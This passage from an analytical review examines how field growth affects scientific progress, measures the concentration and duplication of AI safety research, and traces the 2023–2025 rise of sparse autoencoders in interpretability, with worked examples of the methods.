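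The second mechanism is competition among new ideas. In a small field, an idea can spread gradually as a few people cite the paper and some of their readers look it up. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile. If grains fall one at a time, a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if the sand pours in quickly, many small avalanches run into each other and none gets far.

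A large field might need its canon so that its researchers have read some of the same papers. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers writes one paper a year and reads 100 of the year's new papers, picked at random. Each paper gets an average of 100 readers, and any two researchers have read about 10 of the same new papers. In a field of 100,000 researchers with the same habits, each paper still gets about 100 readers, but two researchers have on average only 0.1 new papers in common. If they want to discuss something they have both read, it will probably be an old paper.

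### What changes as fields grow?

Chu and Evans measured the inequality of citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers receive equally many citations and 1 if a single paper receives all the citations. In the largest fields, the coefficient was around 0.5. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations and the bottom half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half slightly more than 20%.

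They also ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers every year and calculated the correlation between one year's ranking and the next, which would be 1 if the order never changed. They measured how long the papers that reached the top 0.1% took to get there. They also used a disruption score, which is positive if more later papers cite a paper without the work it built on than cite both.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
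|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between successive top-50 rankings | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| Median time to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | – | Under 1 year |
| Papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers among the 5% most disruptive overall | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

The figures come from curves fitted to the data, and the times are for papers from 1980. A new paper's chance of ever reaching the top 0.1% also fell as fields grew. The few that reached it in large fields did so almost at once, which suggests that they did not build up attention gradually. They also tended to stay there. In fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

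At the shares in the last row of the table, a field with 1,000 papers a year produces 88 highly disruptive ones, a field with 10,000 produces 360, and a field with 100,000 produces 600. A hundred times as many papers yield about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which is roughly what a duplication parameter of 0.4 would give if the number of papers stood in for the number of researchers. By this measure, large fields have steeply diminishing returns but do not advance more slowly in total.

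### Size, age or chance?

Fields usually grow as they age, so the effects of size and age are hard to separate. A young field might try many approaches, settle on a good one, and then attract more people because the approach works. Chu and Evans say in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule this out directly. When they compared each subject with itself over time and adjusted for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing.

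By that estimate, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers a year would raise the correlation by 0.18. The raw difference in the table is 0.49, so more than half of it probably comes from age and other differences between fields. Chu and Evans have put their yearly figures for each subject online, so others can test different adjustments.

Part of the remaining 0.18 could be due to chance. Suppose two papers ranked next to each other in a small field typically receive 10 and 9 citations a year. If the yearly counts vary randomly around those averages, the lower-ranked paper will overtake the higher one more than a third of the time. If they typically receive 1,000 and 900, it will happen only about 1% of the time. Rankings would therefore become more stable as citations increased, even if researchers didn't change how they read and cited. Chance also helps papers in small fields reach the top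 0.1% for a single year, which is enough to count as success in Chu and Evans's measure.

The citations of individual authors provide better evidence that a field's size matters. In electrical and electronic engineering, when the field published ten times as many papers, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. That is a large change, since those papers received only 1.5% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year. The field's size when an author first published made far less difference. Researchers who trained when the field was smaller apparently changed their habits along with everyone else.

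The answer also depends on what counts as a field. Chu and Evans used the subjects in the Web of Science, a citation database, and acknowledge that progress may now happen in smaller specialities. The roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount of AI safety probably publish no more than a few thousand papers a year, which would put AI safety near the small end of the range of field sizes they studied. But many of these people also read and publish in machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in the data.

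### Is a stable canon a bad sign?

A paper from 1976 was the most cited in molecular biology every year from 1982 to the end of the data, yet Chu and Evans admit that few would call the field stagnant. The paper describes a way to measure how much protein a sample contains, and biologists who use the method cite it however original their own findings are.

*It's all too much* (2021), a *Physics Today* editorial about the study, considered whether useful methods like this explain the whole pattern. It rejected this explanation for physics because the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not methods papers. One of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of the Nobel Prize for the blue LED. But one journal is weak evidence about 241 subjects, and the molecular biology example supports the explanation.

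A stable canon can also mean that researchers have settled the basic questions and are now applying the answers. Citations also miss some of the most successful ideas, because researchers stop citing a discovery once it is standard textbook material. To show that a large field has slowed, someone would need to measure what its researchers found out, for example how quickly they improved a treatment or resolved a dispute.

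New tools can spread quickly even in a very large field if researchers can test them for themselves. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post that finds the hypothesis "very plausible", makes an exception for such tools, citing CRISPR gene editing and deep learning. A researcher who doubts a new way of classifying images can try it on their own data within days. A broad theory of intelligence is harder to check, so its supporters depend more on others being willing to read and discuss it. If this is right, growth does more harm to research that is slow or expensive to check.

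### Do other studies find the same pattern?

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) examined several disciplines in another database, OpenAlex, in *The Gerontocratization of Science*. They also found that citations became more unequally distributed among papers over time and that the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year. The papers that together receive 80% of citations became a smaller share of the literature, and their average age rose by almost five years.

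However, the share of papers that nobody cited within two years fell in every discipline. New papers still find some readers, as in the reading example above, even though few become famous. Houssard and colleagues followed disciplines through time, so their data don't separate size from age either. They therefore simulated a literature in which papers gain citations through random discovery and existing popularity. When this literature grew exponentially, the canon aged and new work lost influence. Growth alone can therefore produce the pattern, but other causes may have contributed in real disciplines.

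*Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes a different simulation, in which the most-cited papers changed more often as the literature grew, because a larger literature contained more excellent papers that could replace them. Each simulated author could read 120 papers and cite 40. As the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, the Gini coefficient of citations rose from 0.49 to 0.64, and the correlation between a paper's quality and its citations fell from 0.95 to 0.74. These changes support Chu and Evans's concern that readers overlook good work. Growth makes citations more unequal in both models, but whether it also keeps the same papers the most cited depends on how authors choose what to read and cite.

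### Has research become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Their measure, the CD index, is closely related to the score that Chu and Evans used:

CD = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

*N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only its references. If these are 10, 5 and 85, the index is 0.05. The highest possible score is 1, which a paper gets when later papers cite it and none of them cite its references.

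A paper also scores 1 if the database has lost its reference list, because no later paper can then appear to cite its references. On 12 August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, who argued that such errors are common in older records and caused most of the decline. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst's team counted about 970,000 papers that scored 1 in the original analysis, most with no recorded references. When the team checked a random hundred such papers, 93 did have references.

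According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, almost the entire decline disappears after correction. The critique's title claims only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Nature* the same day. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, they reran the analysis with the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a large decline, equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also say that a fifth of the critics' sample isn't research and includes obituaries and children's books. The two sides still disagree about whether the critics correctly reconstructed the original dataset.

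Even with perfect records, longer reference lists would still distort the index, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) pointed out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. A paper with more references has a larger *N*ₖ, which pulls the index towards zero. In the example above, doubling *N*ₖ cuts the index from 0.05 to 0.027, although the paper is just as original. After adjusting for this and other factors in 7.8 million articles, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness rose very slightly between 2005 and 2015.

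Longer reference lists can also turn a positive score negative, which affects the share of disruptive papers that Chu and Evans reported. Suppose a later paper that cites a study has a 2% chance of also citing each of the study's references. If the study has 7 references, 87% of the papers that cite it will cite none of them, so its score will be positive. If it has 51, only 36% will cite none of them, so its score will be negative. Fields were usually smaller when lists were shorter, so this effect could look like an effect of field size. Chu and Evans's results on inequality and the canon don't depend on the disruption score, so they would hold even if the score's critics are right.

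*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper, so it isn't neutral. Many of the studies also share data (20 used the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph), so an error in the data could affect all of them. The studies that don't use citations are more persuasive. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

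Wu and colleagues object that Petersen's data begin in 1995, after the steepest reported decline. But they also list exceptions to the decline, including AI research, where disruption increased after 2014 while the field was expanding quickly. Another study, however, found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. If size reduced disruption as regularly as Chu and Evans's curves suggest, AI research should have become less disruptive as it grew.

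### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests whether established leaders keep new ideas out. It compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leaders survived. Deaths are useful for this test because their causes are mostly unrelated to the state of the subfield.

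After a leader died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the other scientists' output rose by 8.6% on average. Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

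Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leaders had used their control of grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so prominent. After a leader died, fewer outsiders entered if the leader's close collaborators controlled funding or publication. Some evidence also suggests that fewer entered subfields whose members worked closely together or shared a narrow set of methods.

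This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between field size and citations, but it concerns the prominence of individual scientists rather than the size of the field. One dominant figure could discourage newcomers even in a speciality of fifty people, and growth might help if it produces several rival leaders. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, because life scientists mostly work in small, fairly separate groups.

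### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

AI tools could increase the number of papers without any increase in the number of researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to chatbots, and it found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. *Nature* later published the study (University of Chicago, *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*).

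Hao and colleagues measured breadth with software that places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers and measured how much of the space each batch spanned. The AI batches spanned 4.63% less at the median, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists also engaged with each other's work 22% less in AI research. The narrowing seems to occur because AI methods need data, so researchers apply them where large datasets already exist, much like the laboratories in the earlier example that crowd onto the only free dataset on a disease.

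Hao and colleagues say that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but their comparison doesn't establish this. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow set of papers to a broad literature doesn't make the literature narrower. The range would shrink only if researchers gave up more varied work to write the AI papers. Some of the 4.63% difference may also reflect shared vocabulary, since text-comparison software scores papers as more similar when they all mention neural networks.

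*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel on average, both in how it combined existing ideas and in the objects it studied. It was also cited more, though the benefits depended on how researchers used AI. Both studies could be right, because a biologist who applies a neural network to a well-known protein database may write a more original paper than before while a hundred others do equally original work with the same database.

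## How concentrated and repetitive is AI safety research?

A field is concentrated if a few topics account for most of its papers, and repetitive if many of its papers report results that others have already reported. Either can occur without the other, as with crowding and duplicated work. A hundred papers on one topic may each test a different claim, and papers spread across fifty topics may still duplicate each other's results.

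Several studies have sorted AI safety papers by topic. Repetition is harder to measure. The closest attempt described here covers machine learning and seven other fields, but not AI safety specifically.

### What can each measure detect?

The simplest measure of concentration is a topic's share of all papers. To describe a whole field with one number, researchers often square each topic's share and add up the squares. If three topics have 50%, 30% and 20% of the papers, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the effective number of topics. Here that is about 2.6, so the field is as concentrated as one with 2.6 topics of equal size.

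The sum of squared shares ignores how different the topics are. It treats two ways of tricking a chatbot as no more alike than a way of tricking a chatbot and a mathematical theory of agency. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) also uses two measures that include the distance between topics, based on how often they appear in the same papers. The Rao-Stirling index multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results. If their shares stay the same, a pair of topics therefore adds nine times as much to the index at a distance of 0.9 as at 0.1. The Weitzman measure uses only the distances, so a field can score as diverse even if nearly everyone works on one topic, as long as a few people work on unusual ones.

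Researchers can also compare the text of papers, using software that scores how close two passages are in meaning. This finds papers on the same subject, but it can score two papers as almost identical even when they reach opposite conclusions about the same question. It also matches different versions of the same paper. *How near-duplicate detection improves editors' and authors' publishing experience* (2021), which describes a system at the publisher Elsevier, reports that 25% of manuscripts had a near-duplicate submitted earlier, but in more than 90% of the matching pairs, one manuscript was a resubmission after a rejection. Comparing AI safety preprints with conference papers would raise a similar problem, because many conference papers began as preprints.

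Papers can also be compared by their reference lists. If one paper cites 40 works, another cites 90, and 12 appear in both lists, a common similarity score is 12/√(40 × 90), or 0.2. This score can link papers that use different words for the same idea. But when nearly everyone cites the same famous papers, as in the large fields that Chu and Evans studied, unrelated papers also score highly. Two teams can also reach the same result from different literatures and share hardly any references. Someone has to compare the findings of two papers to learn whether the second added anything to the first.

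### What do safety papers study?

For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro sorted 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 to see whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They argue that it doesn't. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. They also divided the safety papers into 19 subjects in seven groups, which allows a rough measurement of concentration, although that wasn't their aim.

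A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model then gave each of the 3,172 candidates a subject and checked whether safety was a main goal, which it confirmed for 2,182. Silva and Oduro repeated the work on a sample with another company's model, which chose the same subject group for 85% of the safety and ethics papers they compared. Classification errors could therefore shift a group's share by several percentage points.

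Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and their subjects changed:

| Subject group | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how ideal agents reason and act) | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Everything else | about 9% | about 7% |

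Silva and Oduro describe this as a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them, and say that agent foundations "almost disappeared". Its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the number of papers rose slightly, from 6 of 34 to about 8 of 1,282. Interpretability's share fell by 23 percentage points while its count grew from 19 papers to about 417. Most of the added papers were about other subjects, but these figures are not evidence that researchers abandoned the old ones.

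The 2020 shares are also fragile because they come from so few papers. If the model had put three of the 19 interpretability papers in another group, interpretability's share would have been 47%.

Part of the shift may come from how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro count only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. Under their rules, a study of how to fool a language model counts as safety, but a similar study of an image classifier counts as reliability. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, the same kind of work would have entered the safety class. The rule for interpretability was looser, and even work on toy models counted as safety if it gave general insight. The 2020 figures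 may therefore overstate how much of the field was trying to understand models.

### How many topics is that?

The effective number of topics depends on whether robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling count as one topic or several. In each row of the next table, interpretability, agent foundations and "everything else" count as one topic each.

| Treatment of the other papers | Effective number, 2020 | Effective number, 2025 |
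|---|---|---|
| One group | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Four equal groups | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| The three groups in *Whose Safety?* | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The first row shows that AI safety became more concentrated as it grew, but the second row, which covers the same papers, shows that its effective number of topics nearly doubled.

The equal split is an assumption. The label names four things, but Silva and Oduro use three groups. Over the six years, 549 papers were in robustness, defence and systemic control, 398 in capability control and unlearning, and 259 in threat modelling, elicitation and evaluations. The last row divides each year's papers in those proportions. This is a reasonable approximation for 2025, which accounts for 59% of all the safety papers, and it hardly matters for 2020, when the three groups had about six papers in total. The best estimate from these data is that safety papers became more evenly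 spread, though by less than the equal split implies.

Even the figure of 4.2 depends on how the papers are categorised. Over all six years, the effective number is 4.1 for the seven groups and 4.9 for the 19 narrower subjects. Those subjects vary widely in breadth. Interpretability is a single subject with 761 papers, including those on sparse autoencoders, while the 259 papers in the threat-modelling group are divided among eight subjects. Splitting interpretability into ten equal parts would raise the effective number from 4.9 to 10.6 without any change in the research.

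The taxonomy is a weaker explanation for how few papers the smallest subjects have. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) make up 72% of the safety papers. There are 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, 2 on control (methods that would keep a model from doing harm even if it tried to) and 1 on biological risk.

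These numbers understate how much such work exists, because Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops, journals and company reports, as well as the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many evaluations would appear. The numbers suggest where to start looking for crowding, but they don't show that interpretability is crowded, since its latest papers might have added more than another paper on control would have.

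### How do other counts compare?

Researchers disagree even about how many AI safety papers there are. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted every article that experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety, including work on bias. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported the total as about 30,000 papers over five years, or 2% of all AI research. Silva and Oduro counted 34 papers for 2020, but from only ten conferences.

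Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts at leading AI conferences for keywords about the safety of generative AI. They found about 600 papers in 2022 (9% of all papers at those conferences) and over 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%). The most common subjects were misinformation and factual errors, followed by discrimination and hate speech. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, research on discrimination would mostly count as ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard wanted to show that researchers neglect harm to users' thinking and mental health, and found 10 papers on it among 18,000 in 2025. Silva and Oduro's taxonomies have no separate category for that subject, so a researcher looking there for neglected topics would miss it.

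Keyword searches can also catch papers that merely mention safety. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) manually screened the titles and abstracts of 790 language-processing papers that had passed a keyword filter. It rejected more than a third, leaving 497 judged to focus on alignment.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader definition of safety that includes general robustness and explanation. Of 1,882 papers that they had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro's first model put only 27% in the safety class, 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning.

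Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to find out who works with whom. They examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and linked researchers who had written a paper together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links joined people in the same category. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher were within five links of each other 16.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random.

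They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people would exist in the same network without any divide between the two communities.

Co-authorship shows where duplication could go unnoticed, but not whether the two communities study the same things. Both work on the problem of opaque models, for example, but ethics researchers call it "transparency" and safety researchers call it "interpretability". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that the text of safety papers had become more like that of ethics papers over time. This could be because more of their work overlaps, because safety researchers have started to read ethics papers, or because AI writing tools have made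 everyone's prose more alike.

None of these studies covers online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish. Much work on agent foundations appears there, so its 0.6% share of conference papers may reflect where its researchers publish more than how many there are. A team that reads only conference papers could also repeat a result already posted on a forum, and a count of conference papers would not show the duplication.

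### Has AI research as a whole narrowed?

There is more data on AI research as a whole, but the answer is no clearer. Klinger and colleagues took AI papers from a collection of 1.84 million preprints and used software to sort their words into 557 topics. They measured diversity with the sum of squared shares and the Rao-Stirling index. The paper is often relevant to worries about narrowing, but its main finding is that diversity rose strongly after 2012, during years of very fast growth, and stopped rising from 2017. Research involving companies was less diverse than the rest. The data end in August 2020, before the boom in large language models.

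*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and finds that the Gini coefficient of the topics' shares fell until about 2012 and then rose. Research therefore became more concentrated in the years when Klinger and colleagues found it becoming more diverse. Both studies measure how evenly papers divide among topics, so their results probably differ because they use different selections of papers and definitions of a topic.

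*Paper Espresso* (2026) tracked trending AI papers from May 2023 to March 2026. It measured how evenly they were spread across topics with Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each topic's share. Monthly entropy stayed around 7.9 bits, the value that about 240 equally common topics would give. When the software merged its detailed labels into broad topics, five of them covered more than 56% of the same papers. Both measures are accurate, so AI research can look varied or narrow depending on how broad the labels are. The steady trend is more informative than either level, although trending papers may not be typical of the rest.

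### Do papers repeat each other more than before?

Many researchers believe that people in their field duplicate each other's work. *Position* (2024), which calls for more publication of negative results, argues that machine learning now has so many researchers that even those in specialised areas study the same problems and reach similar conclusions. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, come closer to a direct measurement. They took 300 papers a year from each of eight fields between 2015 and 2025, and compared them with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years. They split the papers into 160-word passages. Two passages matched if they had very similar meanings and shared at least six distinctive terms, but had no author in common and no run of five identical words. This excludes most simple copying.

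From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text matched earlier work. By 2025 the average was 1.34%, and about a quarter of papers had at least one matching passage. In a separate test on machine-learning papers, the 2025 level was 2.78 times the earlier level. The later paper detectably cited the earlier one in only about 5% of matched pairs.

Matching passages can be harmless, because two papers may describe the same background or method but report different experiments. Doron-Arad and Mossel therefore had a language model summarise the main idea of each passage and compare the summaries. Of 9,943 matches with real scientific content, 614 (6.2%) expressed the same idea. There were about 26 such pairs a year between 2015 and 2020, and 139 in 2025.

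This increase suggests that ideas are being repeated more often, but the model looked for shared ideas only among passages that already resembled each other. If chatbots make researchers' wording more alike, more pairs of passages that share an idea will pass the similarity test, and the count will rise even if ideas are repeated no more often than before. Doron-Arad and Mossel say AI writing may have contributed, but they can't identify the main cause. AI writing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rise best fits a start in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

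They also kept the number of earlier papers fixed, so that a larger literature would not produce more matches. This was a sound way to test whether papers have become more alike, but it removes the effect by which growth causes duplication. Suppose any two papers have a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting the same result. In a field with 1,000 other papers, a paper has a 1% chance of matching at least one of them. If the field grows to 10,000 other papers, the chance rises to 9.5%. A researcher who compared each paper with a fixed sample of 1,000 would find 1% both times and conclude that duplication had not increased.

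### How could someone count duplicated results?

A study of duplicated work in AI safety would need to start by listing papers, preprints and forum posts and merging different versions of the same work. Otherwise, a post that became a preprint and then a conference paper would look like three teams reaching the same result. The researchers would then record each work's question, method and main result, because two papers can contain the same paragraph but report different findings.

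Researchers could use software to find pairs of papers with similar text and shared references, then have specialists read them for duplicated work. To estimate how many duplicates the software had missed, they could ask people working on each topic to name pairs they know of, then check how many of those the software had found. For each real match, the specialists would decide whether the second team had meant to replicate the first, and what its paper added. Posting dates would show whether the second team could have known about the first team's result. If two teams posted a week apart, neither could have learned of the other's result in time to change course.

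Each paper should be compared both with a fixed number of works and with everything published up to its date. If the rate of close matches rose only in the second comparison, the cause would be the field's growth. If it rose in both, papers would be getting more alike.

Such a study needs many papers, because twins are probably rare. If 3% of papers had a twin in one period, as in the structural-biology data, and 6% in the next, the researchers would need about 750 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Silva and Oduro found 160 conference papers on safety in 2023 and 580 in 2024, so conference papers alone would be too few to compare single years before 2025.

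To include abandoned projects, the researchers could ask authors how many they had dropped in the past two years, how far along each was, and whose result had made them stop. Dropping a project in its first week wastes little effort, but dropping one after six months of experiments may waste more than publishing a duplicate, because nobody else gets to see the work.

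## Was the rush into sparse autoencoders a case of herding?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks trained to split a language model's internal activity into separate concepts. In 2024 they became one of the most popular tools in mechanistic interpretability. A year later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a much simpler method did better on a safety task. The team gave SAEs lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much work into them.

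Researchers had good reasons to try sparse autoencoders in 2023. The evidence of herding is stronger for 2024, when teams kept improving a score that nobody had connected to any practical use.

### How does an SAE work?

A language model passes text through layers of artificial neurons, and each neuron produces a number called an activation. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't read off what the model is representing from individual activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

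One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are active at once.

Suppose a model has two neurons but needs to represent three concepts. It could give them directions 120 degrees apart:

- cooking: (1, 0)
- football: (−0.5, 0.87)
- law: (−0.5, −0.87)

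A text about football, at strength 2, then produces the activations (−1, 1.73). The subject can't be identified from the first neuron alone, because a text about law at the same strength would also put that neuron at −1.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activations **x** and calculates the strength of each feature, its candidate for a concept:

fᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

The SAE learns the weights **e**ᵢ and the offset bᵢ during training. The decoder then multiplies each feature's strength by its direction **d**ᵢ and adds up the results to rebuild the activations:

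**x̂** = Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢ

(Real SAEs usually add a constant as well.) If the encoder's weights are the three directions above and the offsets are zero, the football text gives −1 for cooking, 2 for football and −1 for law. The encoder replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves only the 2 for football. The decoder then multiplies the football direction by 2 and gets (−1, 1.73), which matches the original activations exactly.

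Nobody tells a real SAE the directions. It finds them by adjusting its numbers to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by α, which favours descriptions that use few features. If the SAE's features lined up with the two neurons instead of the three concepts, it would need strengths of 1 and 1.73 to rebuild the activations for the football text, a total of 2.73, compared with 2 for the football feature alone.

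The method has flaws even in this tiny example. If a text is about both cooking and football, each at strength 1, the encoder gives each a strength of only 0.5. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. With α at 0.2, the loss for the football text is 0.40 if the SAE gives the correct strength of 2, but 0.39 if it gives 1.9.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons. They focused on one SAE with 4,096 features, though their largest had 131,072.

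### From two papers to a standard tool

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, published their paper on 4 October and acknowledged that the other group had investigated the idea independently. Both teams built on a 2022 Anthropic paper about superposition, which had made dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, an obvious next step.

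Cunningham and colleagues hoped that SAEs would be a step towards "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list all of a model's features and explain its computations in terms of them, and so guarantee that it would not do dangerous things such as deceive people. Even a small chance of achieving this could justify a lot of work on SAEs.

In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, which showed that the method could handle large models. Anthropic also briefly released a version of Claude with a strengthened feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made it bring up the bridge constantly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in an early-2024 progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study how SAEs work.

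Shared tools soon saved newcomers much of the initial work, which gave them a good reason to choose SAEs even if they doubted the grander hopes for them. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained SAEs for its open Gemma models. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone could type a sentence and see which features it activated. Researchers also shared training code.

Researchers also produced a run of new designs. The table lists five prominent ones.

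| Variant | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 2024 | Decides which features are active separately from how strong they are, to avoid the underestimate described above |
| TopK | 2024 | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input |
| JumpReLU | 2024 | Learns a threshold that each feature must pass to count as active |
| BatchTopK | 2024 | Fixes the number of active features for a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others |
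| Matryoshka | 2025 | Trains nested sets of features, from a small general set to a large detailed one |

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, co-wrote the papers on four of these five SAE variants, so the five don't represent independent judgements that SAEs were worth improving. The other variant, TopK, came from OpenAI, but *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) traces its central idea to a 2014 paper.

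Counts of papers give only a rough idea of the growth. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) selected 138 SAE studies for their survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. One is from 2023, 18 are from 2024, 53 are from 2025 and 66 are from 2026. They warn that these counts are not a growth curve. The studies are a selection, and a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts towards 2025.

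*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 23 papers from 2024 under the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science database, up from 9 in 2023 and 3 in 2022. The database had 1,963 papers from 2024 on explainable AI in general. It misses much of what interpretability researchers post online, but the comparison suggests that the rush involved only a small part of the wider effort to explain AI systems.

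### What did the new designs improve?

Most of the new designs aimed for a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, meaning a smaller error with the same number of active features. Researchers can calculate this for any SAE with little compute, but it is hard to tell how much a given improvement matters. Bricken and colleagues had warned about this in 2023, after searching for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and finding nothing satisfactory.

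Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that reconstruction can be a misleading measure of whether an SAE has found the true features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

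In an easier version where every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues had set all four designs to the correct average number of active features. They attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which keeps exactly that number active for every input. But the rule can fail if the number is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number it kept rose from 20 to 50. Researchers who train an SAE on a real language model do not know the right number.

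Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned meaningful features, these versions should have done much worse.

| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
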